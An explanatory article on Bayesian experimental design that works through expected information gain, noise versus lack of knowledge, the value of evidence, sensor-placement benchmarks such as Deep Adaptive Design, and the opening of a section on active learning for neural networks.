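# Choosing Experiments with Bayesian Predictions: Information Gain and Uncertainty in High-Stakes Decisions

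## From competing theories to predictions, experiments and decisions

Bayesian experimental design is a branch of statistics for choosing which experiment to run next. Researchers write down several competing theories, assign each a probability, and work out what each available experiment would probably show. They then run the one from which they expect to learn most. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) lists successes in psychology, physics, bioinformatics, neuroscience and engineering. Astronomers have used the method to schedule observations of a star to work out its planet's orbit, and neuroscientists have used it to pick which neurons to stimulate (both examples are from the opening review in Foster's 2021 Oxford thesis, *Variational, Monte Carlo and Policy-Based Approaches to Bayesian Experimental Design*).

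The same predictions can also inform decisions. Someone deciding whether to give a drug or evacuate a coast wants to know how likely harm is and how much that estimate depends on which theory is right. Both uses need only a few quantities, and an example with three theories is small enough to compute them all by hand.

### Theories and the average of their predictions

A theory here is one candidate account of how the world works that gives a probability to every outcome of every experiment. "This test comes out positive nine times in ten" could be part of a theory, but "the compound is probably fine" is too vague. A set of theories with a probability attached to each is a world model. A theory's probability before some piece of data comes in is its prior, and its probability afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' rule calculates the posteriors by multiplying each theory's prior by the probability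 it gave to the observed outcome, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Each posterior then becomes the prior for the next piece of data.

In this example, three theories, T1, T2 and T3, describe how a new compound acts in the body. The evidence so far gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A laboratory can run one of three tests, A, B or C, each with a positive or negative result. The last row of the table is needed only later, when somebody has to decide whether to give the compound to a patient.

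| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the theory | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chance that A is positive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that B is positive | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that C is positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the compound does harm | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.4 |

The probability of a positive result from A is the average of its probabilities under each theory, weighted by how probable each theory is: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive probability. For both B and C, it is 0.5.

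In everyday data analysis, analysts often pick the best theory and ignore the others. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) argued in *Bayesian model averaging* that analysts who select one model and proceed as if it had generated the data become over-confident and make riskier decisions than they think. They recommended averaging over the models instead, which gave better predictions on new data in their examples. The size of the gain varies, and one commentator on the paper added error bars to the liver-disease example and called the result "hardly a rousing victory". Hinne and colleagues explain the averaging with a late train. If the railway began major construction this morning, the delay will last for weeks, but you would probably have heard about that, so the scenario has a low prior and adds little to the forecast.

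All of these figures depend on the forecaster's own beliefs, so they can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. The test is calibration, which means that about 70% of the things a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. Checking this takes a long record of forecasts. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) points out that an action can be optimal under a person's beliefs even when those beliefs match reality badly, so someone has to check the forecasts against an outside source of truth. Calibration alone also doesn't make forecasts useful. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

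### Noise, lack of knowledge and expected information gain

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is the sum, over all the possibilities, of each probability p multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of 1/p. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, an event with a 90% chance has 0.47 bits, and a certainty has zero. The three theories, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, have an entropy of 1.485 bits.

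B and C each have a 50% chance of a positive result, and therefore one full bit of entropy, but for different reasons. C is a coin toss under every theory, so knowing the right theory would not help anyone predict it. This kind of randomness is noise, which much of the machine-learning literature calls "aleatoric". The result of B is fairly predictable under any one theory (0.47 bits), and the forecast is 50% only because the theories disagree. The remaining 0.53 bits of B's entropy are epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data can reduce.

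The laboratory should clearly prefer B to C, and expected information gain (EIG) quantifies that preference. EIG is the expected reduction in the entropy of the theories' probabilities, averaged over an experiment's possible results. A positive result from B would change the probabilities to 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, with an entropy of 0.566 bits. A negative result would change them to 0.1, 0.54 and 0.36, with an entropy of 1.343 bits. The two results are equally likely, so the expected entropy after B is 0.954 bits. The entropy is now 1.485 bits, so the EIG of B is 0.531 bits.

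That is the same 0.53 as before, when the calculation involved only the result of B and never touched the posterior of any theory. The agreement is exact and holds for every experiment. Write p(T) for the probability of a theory now, p(T | y) for its probability after a result y, p(y | T) for the chance of y under that theory, and p(y) for the averaged forecast. Bayes' rule rearranges into

p(T | y) / p(T) = p(y | T) / p(y).

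(Check it with a negative result from A. The probability of T3 goes from 0.2 to 0.69, a factor of 3.46. T3 gave that result a chance of 0.9 and the averaged forecast gave it 0.26, which is also a factor of 3.46.) Now take the logarithm of both sides and average over every pair of theory and result, weighting each pair by how likely it is. The left side becomes

EIG = entropy of the theories now − expected entropy of the theories after the result,

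and the right side becomes

EIG = entropy of the predicted result − average entropy of the result under each theory.

Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information of theory and result. It is symmetric, so on average, knowing the result would reduce uncertainty about the theory by as much as knowing the theory would reduce uncertainty about the result.

| Test | Forecast of a positive | Entropy of the result | Average entropy under each theory (noise) | EIG |
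|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The version that starts from the predicted result is usually easier to use because it doesn't require computing a new posterior for each possible result. This advantage hardly matters with three theories and two results. When the theories form a continuum, even the averaged forecast has to be estimated, and the computation becomes a serious obstacle.

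According to Foster, choosing the experiment with the least predictable result works only if the noise is the same for every candidate. A and B both have 0.47 bits of noise, so ranking them by the entropy of the result is safe. If C were included, the same ranking would favor C, even though its result is as uninformative as a coin toss.

The figures also apply only to the next experiment. If the laboratory runs A and gets a positive result, the probabilities of T1, T2 and T3 become 0.61, 0.36 and 0.03. Repeating A would then yield an expected 0.07 bits, because T3 is already unlikely and A cannot distinguish T1 from T2. B would still yield 0.51. Rainforth and colleagues describe the traditional form of Bayesian adaptive design as recomputing the EIG after each result and running the experiment with the highest value. This usually works better than fixing all the experiments in advance.

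This way of scoring experiments goes back to the British statistician Dennis Lindley. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) took the entropy that Claude Shannon had introduced for communication and applied it to a scientist's knowledge before and after an experiment. He intended the measure for experiments whose object is "to gain knowledge about the world" rather than to reach decisions.

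### When the theories matter less than the decision

But suppose we must decide whether to give the compound to a patient. Giving it brings a benefit of 1, and the harm in the last row of the first table, if it happens, subtracts 20. If the probability of harm is p, giving the compound has an expected value of 1 − 20p, and withholding it has a value of 0. So we should give it only if p is below 5%. The probability of harm above which we refuse an action, here 5%, is called the harm threshold.

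Someone who relies only on T1, the most probable theory, puts the chance of harm at 1% and acts, expecting to gain 0.8. T2 also gives 1%, so theories with a combined probability of 0.8 give that figure. But the average over all three theories is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.088, or 8.8%, and at that chance of harm acting has an expected loss of 0.76. T3 contributes 8 of the 8.8 percentage points, enough to change the decision, even though its probability is only 0.2. The railway's secret construction project had almost no effect on the average because hardly anyone would believe in it.

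As things stand, then, the right choice is to refuse. Could a test change that?

| Test and result | Chance of the result | Chance of harm afterwards | Best choice | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A positive | 0.74 | 2.1% | act | 0.59 |
| A negative | 0.26 | 28% | refuse | 0 |
| B positive | 0.50 | 2.6% | act | 0.49 |
| B negative | 0.50 | 15% | refuse | 0 |

Weighting the value of each result by its probability gives 0.44 for A, 0.24 for B and 0 for C. Learning the right theory for certain would be worth 0.64, so A provides about two-thirds of that value. A is worth more than B even though B has the higher EIG, because many of B's bits go towards separating T1 from T2, which agree about the harm. A separates these two mild theories from the dangerous one, which is the only distinction that matters to the patient.

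An experiment can be informative about the theories and still have no value for a decision. After a positive result from A, the chance of harm is 2.1%, which is low enough to act. Running B at that point would still provide an expected 0.51 bits about the theories, more than A offered at the start. But a negative result from B would raise the chance of harm only to 3.3%, and a positive one would lower it to 1.2%. Both are under the threshold, so neither result would change the decision to act.

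An experimenter can also measure expected information about something other than the theories. Rainforth and colleagues note that an EIG can be defined for almost any quantity of interest, including a future prediction, and *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) compares Lindley's measure with its counterpart for predictions. If the target is the harm, A is expected to give 0.10 bits and B 0.04, out of a possible 0.17. The ranking now agrees with the decision, but this isn't guaranteed in other cases, because entropy doesn't account for the loss of 20 from harm or the benefit of 1.

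Bickford Smith and colleagues would go further and derive the measure of uncertainty from the decision itself. They define uncertainty as the expected loss from the best choice one can make given one's beliefs. If the task is to guess a number and the penalty is the squared error, uncertainty is the variance. If the task is to state probabilities and the penalty is the logarithmic score, it is entropy. Entropy is therefore the right measure for one kind of decision, and two people with different stakes have good reason to use different measures. For the compound, the expected drop in uncertainty under this definition equals the value in the decision table, 0.44 for A and 0.24 for B.

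One experiment can be better than another whatever the stakes, but few pairs of experiments can be ranked this way. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) builds on a criterion from the statistician David Blackwell. Experiment E is at least as good as F for every decision if someone who has the result of E could simulate the result of F with a random device, without knowing which theory is right. A coin is enough to simulate C, so A and B both rank above it. Neither A nor B ranks above the other. The result of B has the same distribution under T2 and T3, so no processing of it can distinguish those theories, as A does. Likewise, the result of A has the same distribution under T1 and T2, which B does distinguish. Any single-number summary, including EIG, ranks A and B anyway, and Ginebra thinks the number should capture whichever aspect of the information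 one cares about most.

A negative result from A also has a surprising effect. It makes the laboratory about twice as uncertain about harm, even though it reduces the uncertainty about the theories from 1.49 bits to 1.18. Before any test, the chance that the compound will do harm is 8.8%, which gives an entropy of 0.43 bits. A negative result raises the chance to 28% and the entropy to 0.86 bits. A is still a good test, because information gain is an average over results, and on average A lowers the entropy about harm from 0.43 bits to 0.33. An individual result can raise it, typically by increasing the probability of a theory under which harm is likely.

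For the harm question, the formula attributes 0.26 bits to noise and 0.17 to lack of knowledge. Unlimited data would single out one theory, leaving 0.08 bits of entropy if that were T1 or T2 and 0.97 if it were T3. The 0.26 is an average of these two values, weighted by the theories' probabilities, and is close to neither. Bickford Smith and colleagues make the general criticism that the epistemic part is only an estimate of how much uncertainty will eventually go away, and that it can be badly off. They still think it is useful for choosing data, mainly as a rough measure of how the next observation will change the model's parameters.

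The division also depends on which theories are on the list. Foster notes that what counts as noise under one model can count as epistemic uncertainty under a richer one. If someone proposed a theory in which C depends on the sample's temperature, part of what looked like chance would become something we could learn about. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, report that some researchers doubt whether the dichotomy means anything, while others defend it and blame particular mathematical frameworks for its failures. They propose deriving the rival measures from two choices, a model and a scoring rule. Their proposal also includes a separate term for the distance between the model and reality, which generally cannot be calculated without knowing the truth.

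### Why free evidence should not hurt, and when it can

No test in the example had a negative value. This follows from a theorem whose best-known proof is in a three-page 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the problem Good was answering, which the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised a decade earlier: why should anyone prefer a probability that rests on more evidence? Suppose you are thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. There is one probability that it wins given that the champion jockey is riding, and another given that fact and much other evidence. One school held that a probability is just a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. On that view both probabilities are correct, which leaves unexplained why the better-informed one is a better guide to betting.

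Good's answer was that a person with coherent preferences expects to do at least as well by looking first, provided that looking is free. The compound illustrates the proof. Giving it without a test is worth −0.76 on average, of which cases where A would be positive contribute +0.44 and cases where A would be negative contribute −1.20. Without the test, one choice has to serve for both groups, and the best is to refuse, for a total of 0. The test lets one give the compound in the first group and refuse in the second, for a total of 0.44. Making the best choice for each group separately can never give a lower total than making one choice for all of them. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to taxation, where a government that can pick the best tax regime for each state will raise at least as much total income as one that must apply a single regime to the whole country.

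The two totals are equal if the same act is best whatever the result, as with B after a positive A, or if one is already sure of the result. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms gives these as the only cases in which the gain is zero.

Good had forerunners and acknowledged some of them. Leonard Savage had proved a version of the result in 1954, and Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer treated the value of sampling in 1961. Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey wrote down the idea in the 1920s, in two unpublished manuscript pages. Torsell also names Janina Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician who published a closely related argument in 1931, framed as a series of bets.

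The theorem applies only to the expected gain, so a particular result can still mislead. There is a 2% chance that T3 is right and A nevertheless comes out positive. The laboratory would then give the patient something with a 40% chance of harm, which it would have refused to do without the test. The figure of 0.44 already includes this possibility.

The theorem also rests on assumptions, and each of them can fail:

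- **Looking costs nothing.** That means money, time and lost opportunities. Test A is worth running at any price below 0.44, in the units of the example, and not above.
- **Looking changes nothing else.** Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and, asked whether he is sure that it is, replies that he lit it a little while ago to check. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, has a reader who could find out the villain of a crime novel before choosing between the novel and a biography. The information is free and relevant, and it spoils the novel.
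- **The person will reason well afterwards, and knows it.** Someone who expects to misread the result, or to panic and choose badly, may sensibly decline to look.
- **The possible observations do not overlap.** This one is subtler, and Ahmed and Salow build a case around it.

Their example is a clock with sixty positions and no markings. A glance tells you where the hand is only to within one position either side. Before looking, you can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar. Odd and even are equally likely at that point, so neither bet is worth buying. If you look and the hand is at 53, your evidence leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of those are even, so you bet on even and lose. If the hand is at 52, you are left with 51, 52 and 53, so you bet on odd and lose. You know beforehand that looking will lead you to a losing bet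 wherever the hand is, so you should not look. Philosophers dispute whether evidence ever works like this, since one may doubt that people can fail to know what their own evidence is. A laboratory test with a readout of "positive" or "negative" does not have this problem, but a judgement by eye might.

The proof also assumes Savage's decision theory, in which the state of the world does not depend on the choice. Some philosophers instead rate an act by what it would be evidence of, and the theorem then fails. Skyrms shows this with Newcomb's problem, in which a good predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she foresaw that you would take that box and leave a second one holding a thousand. If you rate acts this way, you would turn down a free look into the closed box. After looking, you would take both boxes, and taking both is evidence that the closed one is empty. Schwarz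 argues that free information can also hurt under the rival causal theory, and gives examples.

The most serious limit for experimenters is probably that the expectation in Good's theorem is taken over the person's own probabilities, so the theorem offers no protection when every theory under consideration is wrong. Suppose the truth were a fourth theory, missing from the list, under which A is positive nine times in ten and the compound does harm 40% of the time. The laboratory that ran the free test would lose 6.3 on average, while the one that didn't run it would lose nothing.

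## Locating hidden sources with a few sensor readings

The standard test problem in Bayesian experimental design is to locate two hidden objects on a plane. Each object emits a signal that fades with distance, and an experimenter with one sensor has thirty readings to find them. Each experiment is a choice of where to put the sensor next. Unlike the compound example, which had three theories and two possible results per test, this problem has infinitely many theories and possible results. The model comes from 2005 work on locating sound sources with wireless sensor networks, and *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) turned it into a benchmark.

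### Why the EIG has no formula here

A theory in this problem is a pair of positions, which makes four numbers. Before any reading, each coordinate has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the sensor stands at distances d₁ and d₂ from the two sources, the strength of the combined signal is

strength = 0.1 + 1/(0.0001 + d₁²) + 1/(0.0001 + d₂²).

The 0.1 is the background signal, and the 0.0001 keeps the signal finite when the sensor is on top of a source. Each reading is the logarithm of the signal strength plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a typical reading is off by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction.

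Suppose there is only one source. A strength of 1.1 means the source is 1 unit away, or between 0.76 and 1.33 units if we allow for typical noise. The source could be in any direction, so its possible positions form a ring around the sensor. A second reading from elsewhere gives a second ring, which usually crosses the first in two places. With two sources, the sensor picks up only the sum of their signals, and the plausible positions can form several separate patches.

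Of the two entropies that make up the EIG of a location, the one due to noise is easy. The noise has the same size wherever the sensor stands, so its entropy is always 0.73 nats. (Papers on this problem use natural logarithms, and the unit is then the nat, which is 1.44 bits.)

The entropy of the predicted reading is the hard part to compute. It depends on the probability of each possible reading, averaged over every pair of source positions, and this four-dimensional integral has no formula. We then have to take the logarithm of the integral and average again over all possible readings, which makes the entropy what statisticians call doubly intractable.

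Some models don't require averaging over possible results. If a reading is an unknown number multiplied by a sensitivity g, plus normal noise with standard deviation σ, and the unknown has a standard normal prior, then every result narrows the posterior by the same amount and the EIG is ½ ln(1 + g²/σ²). *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (2026) uses a test case that becomes linear in this way after taking logarithms. The source problem doesn't, because the sensor adds two inverse squares before the logarithm is taken.

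### Simulations inside simulations

The obvious remedy is to simulate. Nested Monte Carlo estimates the EIG of one candidate location as follows:

1. Draw a pair of source positions from the current beliefs and simulate a reading at the location.
2. Calculate how probable that reading was under the positions that produced it.
3. Draw M fresh pairs of positions, calculate how probable the same reading is under each, and average. This estimates the posterior predictive probability.
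4. Subtract the logarithm of the average in step 3 from the logarithm of the probability in step 2.
5. Repeat for N simulated readings and average the differences.

Taking the logarithm in step 4 introduces a bias, because the logarithm of a noisy but unbiased estimate is too low on average. Suppose the true predictive probability of a reading is 0.5, and step 3 returns 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half. The estimates are right on average, but their logarithms average −0.92, whereas the logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69. The calculation therefore overestimates the information gain by 0.22 nats. Increasing M reduces this bias, but simulating more readings does not, because each one has the same bias.

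Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, showed that the mean squared error falls as 1/N + 1/M², so N should grow as the square of M. Reducing the typical error tenfold then takes about a thousand times as much computation, compared with a hundred times for an ordinary simulated average. When an experiment has only a few possible results, like the positive and negative tests on the compound, Rainforth and colleagues recover the ordinary rate by reusing one set of simulated theories for every result. That method isn't available here because a sensor reading can take any value.

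All this computation scores only one location for one reading. The experimenter also has to search over locations, then update the posterior after each real reading and start again.

### A bound that stops at log(L + 1)

Foster and several co-authors had proposed a modified calculation in 2020. It puts the positions that produced the simulated reading into the average as well, alongside L others drawn from the prior. The score for one simulated experiment is then

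ln [ p(y | T₀) / average of p(y | T₀), p(y | T₁), …, p(y | T_L) ],

where y is the reading, T₀ is the theory that produced it and T₁ to T_L are the comparison theories. It works like a police line-up, in which the score measures how strongly the data favour the true culprit over the average person in the row.

On average, these scores are never above the true EIG, and they rise towards it as L grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/L. Leaving T₀ out of the average gives the nested Monte Carlo estimate again, which on average is never below the true EIG. Researchers usually report both estimates, and the true EIG lies between them, apart from sampling error.

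A lower bound is safer to optimise because wild overestimates cannot distort a search for the highest score. But the number of comparison theories, L, also limits the score. The average includes T₀, so it is at least 1/(L + 1) of T₀'s probability. The ratio therefore cannot exceed L + 1, and the score cannot exceed ln(L + 1). With 1,000 comparison theories, the limit is 6.9 nats, or 10 bits, however informative the experiment is. Each further nat requires 2.7 times as many theories, so 20 nats would require about 485 million.

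Thirty readings can easily provide more than 6.9 nats in total. Foster and colleagues trained with 2,000 comparison theories, which set the ceiling at 7.6 nats, and used 500,000 for the final evaluation, which raised it to 13.1. They found that a modest number was enough for training, although near the ceiling the bound is almost the same for a good strategy and a better one.

### Training a network to choose the locations

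Foster and colleagues developed Deep Adaptive Design (DAD), which moves the calculations normally done after every reading to before the experiment. It trains a neural network to choose the next location from all the readings so far. The network is a policy, meaning a function that takes past data and outputs the next experiment. The approach is amortised because the network is trained once and can then be used in any number of later experiments.

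Training needs a single score for a whole sequence of readings, which it gets by adding up the information from each one. The information from the first reading is the entropy at the start minus the entropy after reading 1. The information from the second is the entropy after reading 1 minus the entropy after reading 2, and so on. In the sum, the intermediate entropies cancel, leaving the entropy at the start minus the expected entropy at the end, so training never has to calculate the posteriors in between.

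Each training step draws a pair of source positions, has the network place the sensor thirty times while a simulator supplies the readings, and scores the whole sequence with the contrastive bound. Because the simulated readings vary smoothly with the sensor's location, the software can calculate how a small change to each network weight would change the score and adjust the weights accordingly. Training DAD for this problem took 50,000 such adjustments.

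The order of past readings doesn't affect what they reveal, so the network is designed to ignore it. One part turns each location and its reading into a list of 16 numbers. The network adds these lists together, and a second part turns the sum into the next location to measure.

The trained policy starts by moving the sensor outwards in a spiral. When it gets a strong reading, it takes several more close by. Foster and colleagues compared it with random locations, with thirty locations optimised in advance, and with a conventional adaptive method that maximises the information from the next reading only. The last column below converts the totals into the spread that each of the four coordinates would have at the end, from a starting spread of 1, if the remaining uncertainty were bell-shaped and evenly divided among them.

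| How the 30 locations are chosen | Total information (lower and upper bound, nats) | Time to make the choices | Equivalent final spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.30 to 8.32 | under 0.01 seconds | 0.13 |
| Fixed in advance | 8.84 to 8.91 | under 0.01 seconds | 0.11 |
| One step ahead | 8.78 to 9.06 | 2.5 hours | 0.11 |
| Trained policy (DAD) | 10.93 to 12.38 | 0.05 seconds | 0.05 to 0.07 |

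The bounds for DAD are much further apart than the others because its total is close to the evaluation's ceiling of 13.1. DAD still ranks first, since its lower bound is above every other method's upper bound. Sixteen separate training runs produced nearly identical scores, and the network also did well when deployed with a number of readings other than thirty.

DAD needs a formula for the probability of a reading under each theory. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) removed that requirement, so a simulator is enough. Its policies also beat the one-step method on this problem.

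### One step ahead or several

In the table, the one-step method does no better than thirty locations fixed in advance, even though it adapts to every reading and takes hours to run. Foster and colleagues suggest two reasons why DAD beats it. First, the one-step method has to approximate the posterior after each reading, and a poor approximation leads to poor choices. This is a real danger when the plausible positions form several patches. Second, the method is greedy, meaning it chooses the best next reading without considering what later readings could do.

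Their paper illustrates the second reason with the problem of cutting a line of length 1 into three pieces that are as even as possible. The best single cut is in the middle, but the best second cut is then at a quarter or three-quarters. If you plan both cuts together, you put them at one third and two thirds.

To separate the two reasons, they reduced the problem to one source on a line, with a standard normal prior and two readings. The best one-step choice can then be calculated by numerical integration, which rules out poor approximation as the explanation. The one-step strategy puts the sensor at 0, the centre of the prior. That reading gives the distance to the source but not the side it is on, so the second reading goes left or right with equal probability. DAD takes the first reading at about −0.4. This is less informative on its own, but about two-thirds of the probability lies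 to the right, and DAD always takes the second reading on that side. Its two readings together give more information than those of the exact one-step strategy.

Planning ahead helps, but it is unclear how much of DAD's lead in the full problem comes from planning. A one-step method that barely matches a fixed plan probably does poorly mainly because its posteriors are bad. The psychology experiment supports this explanation. It uses twenty questions of the form "Would you prefer £R today, or £100 in D days?" to estimate two numbers describing a person's patience. A one-step method built for that task reached 4.5 nats and DAD reached 5.0, a much smaller gap than in the full problem.

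Planning several experiments together should help most when an experiment that reveals little by itself makes a later one more informative. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for rewarding several steps at once when training language models to ask questions.

### Retraining in the middle of the experiment

A fixed policy has to work for every possible sequence of readings, but a real experiment produces only one. *Step-DAD* (Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) therefore continues training during the experiment. It runs the trained policy for the first few readings, calculates the posterior, and uses it as the new prior for a short extra round of training for only the remaining readings. The cancellation described above justifies this, because the information already collected is a separate term that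 later choices can't change.

One test used one source and ten readings. Random locations gave 3.6 nats of information, a fixed plan 3.9, and DAD between 7.04 and 7.09. Retraining DAD after the sixth reading, with 2,500 extra adjustments, raised the total to about 7.76, which would shrink the equivalent spread of each coordinate from 0.03 to 0.02. With two, four and six sources, retraining added 0.70, 0.43 and 0.42 nats. Retraining helped most just after the halfway point, when there are enough readings to learn from and enough left to benefit from it. About a minute of computing was enough for a clear gain. A policy initially trained with 10,000 adjustments instead of 50,000 matched or beat the fully trained DAD if it was retrained after the fourth reading or later.

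These numbers are not comparable with those in the table above. DAD scores about 7 here and about 11 there because the earlier experiments used two sources and thirty sensor readings. Papers on this benchmark use different settings, so only comparisons within a paper mean much. *JADAI* (2025), which proposes training the policy and the posterior calculation together, lists the settings that differ, including the prior and the numbers of sources, readings and comparison theories.

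The most useful result in *Step-DAD* may be how the method performs when the prior is wrong. Hedman and colleagues trained a policy under one prior and then placed the sources according to another. As the two priors moved apart, the information DAD collected fell to essentially zero, probably because the policy took readings where there were no sources and picked up mostly background. Step-DAD still collected some information in every case, because the first readings corrected part of the mistake.

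That test changed only the prior, though, and the signal still followed the inverse-square law that the model assumed. If a wall reflected the sound, every theory's predictions would be wrong for every reading, and recalculating the posterior under the same law would not correct them. Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly address misspecification.

In *Bayesian Experimental Design via Contrastive Diffusions*, Iollo, Heinkelé and colleagues (2024) reduce the computation needed during the experiment instead of training a policy. Improving a sensor's location step by step requires knowing how the EIG changes as the sensor moves. Earlier methods simulated many readings and sampled a separate posterior for each. Iollo and colleagues sample one distribution, a weighted geometric average of all those posteriors, and then reweight the same samples for each simulated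 reading. They also alternate small improvements to the samples with small improvements to the location, instead of finishing one before starting the other.

Their method needs only samples from the prior, so the prior can be a diffusion model, a type of neural network that generates images. In one demonstration, the unknown is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, and no one could write down a formula for a prior over such images. Each experiment reveals a patch of 7 by 7 pixels. The method picks seven patches in turn and reconstructs the image from them.

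### When rare events dominate the logarithm

All the methods so far estimate the average logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Wu, Liang and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Expected Information Gain* that the logarithm makes the result unstable, and that better estimators cannot fix this.

Their example compares a standard normal distribution with one that is identical except that 1% of its probability sits in a narrow bump around 10. A standard normal almost never produces a value of 10, so the log ratio of the two densities there is about 47 nats per point. Among 1,000 samples from the second distribution, we expect ten from the bump, but seven or thirteen would not be unusual. The estimated divergence is 0.32 nats with seven and 0.60 with thirteen, and the other 990 or so samples hardly affect it. The same problem arises in an experiment where most readings give little information and a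 few give a lot, because the score depends on how many of the rare readings happen to turn up in the simulation.

Errors in the model can have a similar effect. Scientists often replace a slow simulator with a fast approximation. If the approximation gives almost no probability to a reading that is possible under the full simulator, the logarithm can become arbitrarily large, even though the two probabilities differ very little in absolute terms.

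Wu and colleagues propose scoring an experiment by how far it is expected to move the posterior from the prior, using distances between distributions that contain no ratio. The most intuitive is the Wasserstein distance. If the prior and posterior are two heaps of sand, it is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is mass times distance moved. In the example, the bump of 1% at a distance of 10 contributes about 0.1. If the bump were at 20, its contribution would double, whereas the logarithm for each of its points would roughly quadruple. The distance still rises with the number of rare samples, but more gradually. Wu and colleagues also prove that for some of these distances, an error in the model changes the score by at most a fixed multiple of the error. For the Wasserstein distance, this result requires further assumptions, such as a prior with thin tails.

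The test with 64 unknowns uses the simple model with a formula, so the exact EIG is known. For the most sensitive of three candidate experiments it is 262 nats, but the standard calculation, nested Monte Carlo, returned 134,000 with 512 comparison theories. Theories drawn at random fit 64 precise readings very poorly, so the average in step 3 is tiny and its logarithm is large and negative, which makes the estimate far too high. The contrastive bound would be far too low, because with 512 comparison theories it cannot exceed 6.2 nats. It would make the three experiments look about the same, although their exact EIGs are 104, 192 and 262 nats. A neural network that estimates a squared Wasserstein distance was within about 2% of the exact value for all three.

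Another of their tests is closer to the source problem. The experimenter observes only the squares of some unknowns, so a result doesn't determine their signs, much as one reading doesn't determine the direction of a source. A common shortcut estimates the EIG by fitting a single bell curve to the posterior. When the posterior has two separate peaks, the curve puts its mass between them. In this test, that exactly reversed the ranking of five candidate experiments. The bell curve caused the error, since the exact EIG ranked the five sensibly.

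In a test on estimating a person's preferences, Wu and colleagues considered only every eighth candidate experiment and measured how far the best remaining one fell short of the best overall. The loss was 5% of the range for the Wasserstein distance and 23% for the EIG. This does not establish that we learn more from experiments chosen with the Wasserstein distance, because each criterion was judged against its own curve, and a flatter curve automatically gives a smaller loss. Wu and colleagues did not test the source problem, and they left sequences of experiments to future work.

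*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) changes how the expected information gain (EIG) is averaged but keeps its logarithm. The resulting score is approximately the EIG with a penalty for experiments whose information gain varies a lot between results. Estimating the score still requires nested Monte Carlo, which introduces the usual bias.

Replacing the EIG also changes which experiments are best. In the test with squares, one candidate observes eight moderately informative unknowns, and another observes four very informative ones and four that are almost useless. The second is better by the exact EIG, 11.6 nats to 10.0, but the first is better by the exact Wasserstein score. The EIG also stays the same if we describe the unknowns on a different scale, for example by their logarithms, which the linear test case mentioned earlier relies on, whereas a distance depends on the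 scale. This is awkward for a theory about the rates of chemical reactions, since nobody can say whether the rate or its logarithm is the natural unit. But for someone who has to dig where the source is, being wrong by ten metres is worse than being wrong by one, and a score measured in metres reflects that.

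## Choosing which data to label for a neural network

A hospital may have 100,000 photographs of moles and enough money to pay a dermatologist to diagnose a few hundred of them. In active learning, a program chooses which ones. Labelling any one photograph is a possible experiment, and the diagnosis is its result. The program scores every unlabelled photograph, the dermatologist labels the one with the highest score, and the network trains on all the photographs labelled so far. This repeats until the money runs out.

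A label can take only a few values, so averaging over the possible results is easy. Unlike in the sensor problem, the difficulty comes from the theories, because each one is a setting of perhaps a million weights, and no single weight has a meaning of its own.

### A network as a set of theories

A classifier with fixed weights gives a probability to each possible label of any image, so it meets the definition of a theory. In principle, we could put a prior on the weights and update it with Bayes' rule. Nobody can do this exactly for a million weights, so researchers collect several versions of the network and treat them as samples from the posterior.

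The most direct way to get several versions of a network is to train it several times from different random starting points, which gives an ensemble. Dropout needs less computation. Many networks use it to limit overfitting, switching off a random share of their units at each training step. If the software keeps switching units off at prediction time, each pass uses a slightly different network, so a hundred passes give a hundred versions from one training run. Other methods replace each weight with a bell curve and draw versions of the network from the curves.

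Suppose we run three images from the pool through four versions of a network that sorts handwritten 1s from 7s. X is an ordinary digit with a short top stroke, Z is a digit written back to front, and S is a smudge.

| | X (ordinary) | Z (back to front) | S (smudge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: chance of a 7 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Version 2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Version 3 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
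| Version 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Averaged forecast | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the label (bits) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average entropy under each version (noise) | 0.47 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
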